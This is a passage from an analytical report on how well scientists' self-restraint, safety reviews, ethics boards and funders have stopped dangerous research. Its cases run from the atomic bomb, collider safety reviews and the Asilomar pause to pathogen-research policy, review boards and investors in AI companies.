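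A bleaker interpretation is that fame, expertise and access to leaders are not enough, and only the people who make a decision can reliably affect it. In 1944 Niels Bohr, one of the most admired physicists alive, urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. Ord believes that Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, but Roosevelt can't have been firmly convinced, because within weeks he had agreed with Churchill to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance.

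The bleaker interpretation fits the later years best. Once the factories existed, officials could ignore a petition and replace a physicist, and Rotblat's departure made no visible difference. The scientists had power earlier, when the project needed a fairly small number of people who were very hard to replace. The claim that they started the race is harder to defend, because Einstein's letter led only to Briggs's slow committee. Checking whether a race is real is sound advice, but it would have been difficult to follow, because the Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German programme until late in the war and the scientists could not investigate for themselves.

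Scientists had the most influence when they recommended something officials already had a reason to want. They mostly succeeded when they asked for a weapon, or for secrecy that would keep one from Germany, but failed when they asked their own government for restraint. The biologists at Asilomar did agree to limit their own work, though no government was relying on their experiments to win a war.

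### Two colliders and the end of the world

Particle colliders revived the fear that physicists might destroy the Earth, this time in peacetime and in public. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote to *Scientific American* to assure readers that it would not create black holes. Journalists started calling because he also mentioned in passing that it might create "strangelets", tiny lumps of a hypothetical substance called strange matter, though he said that this wasn't a plausible danger either.

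A dangerous strangelet would pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole planet was strange matter. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate, including Wilczek, who had already given his opinion in print. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold: strange matter was stable, very small pieces of it could survive, the collider could make them, and they carried a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei repel positive ones. The panel thought each condition unlikely and saw no reason to delay.

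Jaffe and colleagues based their second argument on cosmic rays, particles that cross space at nearly the speed of light. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times without destroying the Moon. But those collisions were only as energetic as those in an older, weaker accelerator, and the group needed further assumptions to extend the argument to gold nuclei at RHIC. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz made a similar argument from exploding stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, and concluded that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt". The two groups agreed that RHIC was safe, but each found a weakness in the other's evidence.

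Kent calculated that, under one set of the panel's assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth was no greater than about one in 10,000. The panel had originally said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, it recalculated the limit as one in 100,000, removed the word "comfortable" and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. With six billion people alive, even the new limit allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths, though the true risk could be zero. The panel also maintained that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation on the basis of the revised report.

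Dar and his colleagues had made a stranger mistake when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. They put the risk at no more than one in 500 million a year, the same figure Parson used in Posner's calculation to defend the collider. Over 500 million years, that upper limit adds up to a probability of roughly one, so it doesn't rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

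In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) reports that one member of the Brookhaven panel called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had taken it up partly to protect the laboratory's reputation. Johnson, a law professor, found that American law largely leaves government agencies to decide whether their own experiments are too risky. When private companies create the risk, he notes, a one in a million chance of killing a single person may be enough for agencies to step in.

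The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, went through much the same process. CERN's management commissioned the main review when the machine was nearly finished, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. In that review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions had hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, about a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the collider's lifetime.

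The comparison is imperfect because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. The LHC's beams collide head-on and could create a new particle, or a microscopic black hole, that moves slowly enough for the Earth to capture it. Ellis and colleagues replied that electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun despite their speed. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged ones, and these stars have survived.

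The 2003 safety study that CERN had previously relied on assumed that any black hole would evaporate almost instantly. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the 2008 review relied mainly on cosmic rays instead, while a CERN committee went further than the reviewers and spoke of "proof". The 2008 case was stronger, which is reassuring, but somewhat less so because the physicists had sounded just as certain with the weaker evidence.

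The reviewers belonged to the field that wanted the experiments, as critics complained, but hardly anyone outside particle physics can check the calculations. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiments to debate the risk well in advance, against a limit that people had already agreed on. The reviewers would still depend on physicists for the science, but physicists could no longer decide what risk was acceptable after seeing the estimate.

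### When the safety argument may be wrong

Independent reviewers can make mistakes too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times what the report claims. A flaw rate of one in a thousand isn't especially pessimistic. One statistical model cited by Ord and colleagues suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred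 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones.

The safety case for RHIC had a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets form, and still found that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

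The formula sets a demanding standard for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it, and concluded that the existing report should not be the final word.

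That last probability is the weak point in their case, because nobody knows how to estimate it. A mistake in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly argued about RHIC that the assumptions that would invalidate the evidence from the Moon would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A physicist who already thinks the disaster far-fetched can therefore accept the formula and still put the risk extremely low. But the formula does undermine very confident estimates. One of the LHC reviewers spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), and no human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure by itself.

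As a remedy, Ord and colleagues suggested using several independent arguments, so that a disaster could happen only if all of them failed. They praised the black hole analysis behind the 2008 review for doing this. They also wanted one team to assess the risk and another to argue that it was real, with each repeatedly criticising the other.

Both colliders ran for years without harm, and the reviewers were very probably right that they were safe. But this outcome is weak evidence that the review process was sound, because even colliders with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster would almost always have run without harm. Both laboratories commissioned the reviews when the machines were nearly ready, and neither review named a level of risk at which the laboratory should stop.

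## Has review stopped dangerous biology or unethical experiments?

Biologists agreed to stop their own experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on bird flu in 2012, both times because they feared what might escape. Yampolskiy and Fox counted the 1974 agreement among their encouraging precedents, and the researchers involved did stop.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. He wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacterium got out of the lab, and he postponed the experiment.

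In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. They kept a few experiments off limits, including those with highly dangerous pathogens.

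The general pause therefore lasted about seven months. Some researchers waited much longer, because the new precautions required them to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, didn't certify the first such strain until the end of 1976.

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. The committee could only advise, but NIH issued the rules in June 1976 and made following them a condition of its grants. The rules still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to its comparison of them with a proposed replacement (NIH, 2026). Companies using their own money could ignore them, and so could foreign laboratories, although many countries wrote similar rules. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government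 was setting up a secret programme to use the new genetics in biological weapons.

Berg later wrote that researchers universally observed the 1974 pause. They had good reasons to comply, since the field was small enough that people knew who could do the experiments, and most American laboratories depended on federal grants. Scientists had also written the rules themselves and feared that Congress, which considered several bills in 1977, would write stricter ones. Researchers who broke the rules could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants.

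Compliance still wasn't perfect. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing with Harvard to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Asilomar is limited as a precedent because the danger turned out to be small. To test a bad case, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval. Scientists had accepted a delay while they worked out precautions, but hardly anyone had to give up a promising line of research permanently. A dangerous AI project might have to stop for good, and the recombinant DNA case doesn't show whether researchers would accept that.

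### Bird flu and the funding pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. A federal advisory body asked journals to withhold the methods but then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.

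In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt on such work, which they extended to about a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the United States introduced new rules for this kind of research the month after the halt ended. The halt delayed further experiments, but the two that had caused the alarm were already finished. NIH had funded them without any special review of whether they should happen.

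The government imposed the next pause. In 2014 staff at one federal laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another, and researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. That autumn the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or more harmful. People call such work gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments. NIH identified 21 affected projects and, according to the *New York Times*, later made exceptions for ten.

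The pause ended in December 2017, when a review framework at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced it. Under the framework, a funding agency such as NIH referred a proposal to a group of experts from across the department if the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The group weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer method would answer the same question. It sent the agency a recommendation, which the agency could reject.

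The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the group had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022. Two were bird flu projects that the pause had affected, and both went ahead. The group was willing to accept the third, also on influenza, with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that avoided enhancing a dangerous pathogen.

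By July 2025 the total had reached four projects. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) cites HHS's account that researchers modified three of them or removed parts, and that the fourth received no money. Over most of the same period, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents and toxins listed as especially dangerous. Most of those probably didn't need the department's review, because working with a pathogen doesn't necessarily mean enhancing it. But nobody outside the agencies could check how many should have gone to the group, and GAO complained that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated".

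The referral decision mattered most in the case of EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH asked whether EcoHealth's plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the funding pause. NIH accepted that the plan was not covered, on condition that the researchers stop and report immediately if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. The viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the episode is not evidence of how the pandemic began. The dispute is about whether EcoHealth met the second of the five conditions for effective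 oversight, that somebody tells the reviewers.

Another gap appeared in 2022, when researchers at Boston University combined the original COVID-19 virus with a protein from the Omicron variant. Their local committee and the city's health authority had approved the work, but NIH's infectious disease institute learned of it from the press. The university said it had no duty to report the experiments because NIH hadn't directly funded them.

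### From review to prohibition

Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described new rules that would send more projects to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to replace the rules within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed the deadline.

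The United States Government (2026) published its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July, more than ten months late. The policy bans federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. In a footnote, the government tells reviewers to weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm, so applying the ban involves judgement.

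Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their work might fall within the definition. If it might, their institution helps them assess the risks, and a single new review body examines the project for the whole government, normally within 90 days. Formally the body only makes recommendations, but an agency that funded work the body had already classed as dangerous would apparently be breaking the ban, so these recommendations have more force than those of the previous body. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from getting more for up to five years.

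The old suspension stays in force until agencies issue guidance and the new reviews are in place. The policy gives agencies until mid-October to set up the review body, but sets two different deadlines for guidance, mid-November and mid-January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned implementation date. Researchers therefore spent most of 2026 under a ban with no working procedure for deciding what it covered. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September, and about half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

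Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter control for years, thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls for objective, published criteria. The microbiologists' society ASM told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training, because banning research on detecting and treating disease carries its own risk.

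Privately funded work remains largely outside the rules, as it was in 1976. The 2025 order told officials to plan for governing research without federal money. Earlier policies had not covered this research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would need a new law. The policy doesn't ban purely computational work either, even when researchers use it to design new forms of a pathogen, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved.

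### Boards that review experiments on people

Committees that approve experiments on human volunteers have a longer record and much more authority. American ones, called institutional review boards, gained that authority largely because of the Tuskegee study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama without treating them, and continued to do so after penicillin became the standard cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected repeatedly in the 1960s. In 1969 officials asked a panel of doctors to consider his complaint, and all but one favoured continuing the study. It ended in 1972, after Buxtun gave the story to a journalist.

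The panel knew that the men were going untreated, so a lack of information can't explain its decision. Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to the modern system, in which a board can refuse a study and must include at least one member from outside the institution. Nobody has exposed an American study like Tuskegee that began under the new system. The boards probably don't deserve all the credit, because patients' rights, medical training and public attitudes to race changed in the same years.

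Researchers have measured the consistency of review boards better than their protection of volunteers. In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues described submitting one low-risk study to the boards of 43 hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted the study from review, another refused it as too risky, and the other 41 approved it after reviews of varying depth. The process took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time. Three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% asked for any change to the study's substance or procedures. Most of the changes concerned the wording of consent forms.

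*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of American institutional review boards. Many of the studies reported inconsistent decisions and delays, but none measured whether the boards protected people. That protection is difficult to measure because serious injuries in research are rare and no institution can run a large set of trials without a board for comparison.

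Delays from review can also lead to deaths. A project in Michigan cut bloodstream infections in intensive care by having doctors follow a checklist of simple steps, such as washing their hands. In 2007 federal regulators decided that collecting the results was research on people and needed fuller review, which interrupted plans to extend the work to other states. They reversed the decision a few months later after public protest. The decision had wrongly held up a very safe project and put patients outside the study at risk.

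Boards also approve dangerous experiments. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling the chemical hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers and the board had missed reports from the 1950s that the chemical could damage the lungs. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough, which the lead researcher didn't promptly report to the board. Regulators then suspended nearly all the university's federally funded research on people for several days. Most companies would face a much weaker reaction from a committee they had appointed themselves.

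### An invented study

In 2009 GAO tested review boards by inventing a medical device company and a gel called Adhesiabloc, which surgeons would pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation to prevent scarring. GAO made the gel resemble devices that regulators treat as a significant risk, and sent the proposed trial to three commercial boards, which review studies for a fee.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) submitted a fake trial to three review boards. Two rejected it because they worried about patient safety. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously without discovering that neither the company nor the lead researcher existed. Congressional investigators found that Coast had turned down only one of 356 proposals in the previous five years. GAO also registered a fake review board with HHS, which accepted it. Coast accused the government of fraud, but the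 deception succeeded only because Coast hadn't made basic checks. Coast agreed to stop approving new studies and soon closed.

A commercial board loses customers if it gets a reputation for refusing studies, and a company that is refused can try another board. Regulators considered making companies disclose earlier refusals but dropped the idea in 2006, partly because they thought companies rarely shopped for a lenient board. Coast's punishment gave other boards a reason to be careful, though few could expect a similar inspection. GAO reported in 2023 that regulators inspected only a small fraction of the country's roughly 2,300 boards each year. It also found that commercial boards' share of reviews for new drug studies had risen from about a quarter in 2012 to nearly half in 2021.

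GAO's test showed that a false approval was possible, but three boards are too few to estimate how common false approvals were. Even if the boards had been selected at random, one approval out of three would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

### Biosafety committees at universities

Institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA work must have a biosafety committee, which judges whether a laboratory's equipment, training and procedures suit the experiment. Jordan based the design for AI on these local committees. GAO found that the committees at federal health agencies use checklists and don't approve a project until the researcher has dealt with every concern.

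Outside surveys gave a worse picture of committees elsewhere. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group campaigning against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for the minutes of their committee meetings. Many sent nothing useful, and some committees had hardly met or had approved projects without meeting. Inactive committees were more likely to have no minutes to send, but busy ones might have ignored the request, so the survey, now more than 20 years old, is better evidence about secrecy than about the quality of review.

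The Sunshine Project did find one serious failure through a records request. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university didn't tell federal regulators as the law required. The group made the infection public in 2007. Regulators suspended the university's work on the most dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

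Since June 2025 NIH has required institutions to publish the minutes of biosafety committee meetings, so anyone can now read such minutes, which the Sunshine Project struggled to obtain. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the recombinant DNA rules with a policy covering all biological hazards, while removing paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve the promise every four years. This is still a proposal, and NIH gave the public until 19 October 2026 to comment. Like the existing rules, the new policy would apply only to institutions with NIH support.

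### Proposals that nobody submits

These committees may prevent more harmful research than they formally refuse. Researchers know roughly what a committee will reject, so they may never propose it. When they change a proposal to win approval, the committee records an approval. GAO reports that when NIH's infectious disease institute decides a proposal needs the department's review, it lets the researchers avoid that review by changing or removing the risky part. The department's total of four doesn't include any experiments they drop at that point.

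A committee that deters dangerous research can have the same record as one that fails to notice it. Suppose a committee receives 100 proposals and refuses one. Researchers may have had ten dangerous ideas, dropped nine because they expected a refusal, and submitted one, which the committee refused. Or they may have submitted all ten, and the committee failed to notice the danger in nine.

Deterrence can also lead researchers to abandon safe work. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the 2026 policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. If it has that effect, researchers will propose fewer dangerous studies but also fewer useful ones, and neither change will show up in a count of refusals.

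Better data could distinguish these explanations. A regulator could repeat GAO's experiment by sending a few hundred invented proposals, some dangerous and some safe, to many committees without warning. That would measure false approvals and false refusals directly, but not how many researchers had given up before applying. Finding that out would require comparing similar laboratories before and after a rule that covered only some of them. If the rule deters people, the number of risky proposals should fall in the laboratories it covers and stay about the same in the others. A rise in the others would suggest that the work had moved.

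Committees could also keep the first version of every proposal, so that independent experts could compare its risks with those of the approved version. If the two were nearly always equally dangerous, the defence that committees improve projects would look weak. Confidential surveys could record what researchers had abandoned and why, although people may exaggerate the burden of rules they dislike.

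The American government has kept almost none of this in a usable form. It has also changed its definition of dangerous research with nearly every new policy, which makes counts from different years hard to compare. The 2026 policy allows the new review body to audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work isn't dangerous. If the body picks the statements at random and publishes how many are wrong, outsiders will have their first real estimate of how much dangerous work the reviewers never see.

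## Do funders turn dangerous projects away?

Most research never comes before a biosafety committee, but nearly all of it needs money. A funder may turn a project down because it will probably fail, or because it might hurt people if it succeeds. Grant panels mainly judge the risk of failure. Agencies that fund work on dangerous pathogens have separate rules for judging the possible harm, but computing has had few such rules.

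Some forms for scoring research proposals do not include harm as a criterion. Reviewers for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which assesses proposals for funders, score innovation, feasibility, the investigators and significance, according to *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee. Three of the four Norwegian funders in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, use excellence, impact and implementation. A worried reviewer could still raise a danger in the comments.

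Reviewers who judge projects only by their chance of success may even favour dangerous ones, because a project usually has to work before it can do much damage. Compton's committee urged a full effort on the atomic bomb once the physics looked practical.

Refusing most applications doesn't ensure that dangerous projects end. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites figures showing that NIH funds fewer than one in six applications and that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects. Suppose 60 dangerous proposals fare like any others, with one in six funded. The panel would fund ten and reject 50, and researchers would abandon 17 to 25 of the rejected projects. That would leave 35 to 43 dangerous projects either funded or not abandoned.

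### How reviewers score unusual ideas

A panel might still stop dangerous research by accident if reviewers disliked anything unfamiliar. Boudreau and colleagues tested how reviewers respond to novelty by running part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators from the school's faculty, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

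A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, with a standard error of 0.64. The difference is about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and among the more conventional ones a little extra novelty raised the score.

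This estimate is less certain than the experiment's size suggests. It uses only the 689 scores given to proposals from the university's own researchers, because the other proposals lacked enough background information. Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read each proposal, but they couldn't randomise how novel it was. They adjusted for the applicant's publications, the topic and the proposal's length, but couldn't rule out that very novel projects really do have worse prospects.

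The result for expertise is firmer because the researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it roughly one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more faults. Experts might also notice more dangers, but nobody asked the evaluators to look for them.

A bias against novelty would give little protection against frontier AI. A larger version of a model that already sells well is a familiar proposal, even if it can do things the old one couldn't. Meanwhile, an unusual safety project might lose its funding.

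### Would another panel decide differently?

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications, a few each, following NIH's procedures. The researchers compared the scores and written criticisms and found no agreement about quality. An application's assessment seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed. The estimated reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 0.14.

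But NIH had already funded all 25 applications, some immediately and others after revision, as Hamilton (2018) explains in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Erosheva and colleagues showed that when proposals are all about equally good, there is little real difference for reviewers to agree on, so reliability falls towards zero. In their data on 72 biomedical applications of every quality, the reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4. When they looked only at the best applications, some of the estimates were zero.

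Hesselberg and colleagues had far more data, with 134,991 reviews from the four Norwegian funders before exclusions. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the scores of the usual three to five reviewers raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would need roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European research programme, reports much higher agreement, so low reliability isn't inevitable.

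Reviewers seem to agree more readily about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for more than 80% of the weaker applications but only about a third of the strongest. Part of the gap arises because only a narrow range of scores counted as fundable. Still, most panels would probably reject a dangerous project that had obvious scientific faults, but one that was excellent science would have a much better chance, and the decision might depend on which reviewers it was given.

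Reviewers who discuss a proposal may persuade each other without getting any closer to what another panel would decide. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) report an experiment with four mock panels, measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers started at 0.08. After they met, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A research team refused by one panel therefore has good reason to try another, and a unanimous vote may rest on less independent evidence than it suggests.

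None of these studies measured how well reviewers recognise danger. Reviewers might be better at that than at ranking good science, especially with a clear definition of danger, but a funder would first have to ask them to look for it.

### A panel that asks about harm

Stanford University has tried reviewing research for risks to society, through its Ethics and Society Review. Committees that protect research volunteers can't easily do this, because under federal guidance they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Much AI research also doesn't involve volunteers. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year.

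Researchers applying for a grant from a large AI institute at Stanford had to submit a statement with their proposal describing the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they would design the project to reduce them. The institute first selected the projects it wanted to fund based on merit, then sent those to a review panel. At least two academics on the panel, from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science, read each proposal and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The full panel discussed the most worrying cases and decided which researchers had to respond. The institute released the money only when the review was complete.

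The panel examined 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 smaller ones, three of them more than once. It eventually recommended funding all 41. The institute could have overruled a recommendation to refuse funding, so the panel could only delay the money.

The panel could accept a change that left the risk in place, as it did with a project on sensing stress at work. The researchers knew that repressive governments or employers might use the technology to monitor people, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the researchers replied with plans to protect the data, which didn't address what might happen after someone commercialised the sensor. They then agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although a company could still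 leave the protections out.

Other promises were easier to check. For example, a team that was building an AI tutor promised to design it for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it with different groups of students. Researchers have to report on their promises each year, so the funder may notice if they drop one.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller projects, and 23 replied. Of those, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews, researchers asked for more guidance on how to think through the risks. These answers suggest that researchers found the burden of review acceptable, but they can't show that the projects became safer. Researchers were judging their own work, nobody had measured their views beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of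 the review.

The design handles one common problem well. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to say what they would do about the risk. But the panel saw itself mainly as helping researchers improve their projects, and its members disagreed about how readily to recommend refusal. The first-year results don't show what would have happened to a project that no redesign could make safe.

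### Paying in stages

Companies building frontier AI get most of their money from investors, parent companies and customers. Investors often pay in stages, giving a company enough to reach its next goal and deciding on further funding when they see the results. They can therefore review the company's work before each new payment, and unlike an ethics panel, they control the money.

Suppose a hypothetical project costs $100 million and has a 20% chance of earning $300 million. An investor who pays everything at once expects to lose $40 million. If $10 million is enough to find out whether the project will work, the investor can pay that first and add the other $90 million only if it will. The expected profit is then −10 + 0.2 × (300 − 90), or $32 million.

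Suppose the project, if it works, also has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster that bankrupts the company. Shareholders normally can't lose more than they put in, so the disaster costs them only the $300 million they would have earned. Their expected profit falls by 0.2 × 0.01 × 300, or $0.6 million, to $31.4 million. The expected damage to everyone else is 0.2 × 0.01 × 50,000, or $100 million. The project is bad for society, but an investor who reviews it carefully at every stage would still fund it.

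Investors also find it hard to stop funding a project. In *Throwing Good Money after Bad?* (2007), Isin Guler found that American venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more funding rounds, even when the expected returns were falling. Guler attributed this to politics inside the firms and outside pressure, including from other investors. A partner who has argued for a company through three rounds may not want to tell colleagues that it was a mistake. Guler studied weak investments rather than dangerous ones, but if investors struggle to abandon a project that is losing money, they will probably find it harder to abandon a profitable one that endangers other people.

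### What the funders of AI companies have asked for

Investors can change how an AI company behaves when they care enough. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The total could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured its business by the end of the year, and it completed a restructuring in October. The condition concerned the investors' rights and returns, but an investor could set a safety condition the same way, for example by holding back half the money until outside testers had approved a model.

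Some staged funding rewards speed. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI brought new data centres into use. The letter wasn't binding, but under its terms, if OpenAI had paused to study a dangerous model and so built data centres more slowly, it would also have received the money more slowly.

Financiers do sometimes decline to fund AI projects. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the investment firm Blue Owl, concerned about debt and the terms of the lease, would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned for OpenAI's use. Oracle replied that its development partner had picked a different investor and that the deal was on schedule.

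Customers can also push towards more risk. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense moved to cut off Anthropic, the developer of Claude, after the company refused to lift its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

None of these funders or customers held back an AI project because it might be dangerous. Others may have, but investors usually turn companies down in private and don't have to give reasons, so a few public examples can't show how often that happens.

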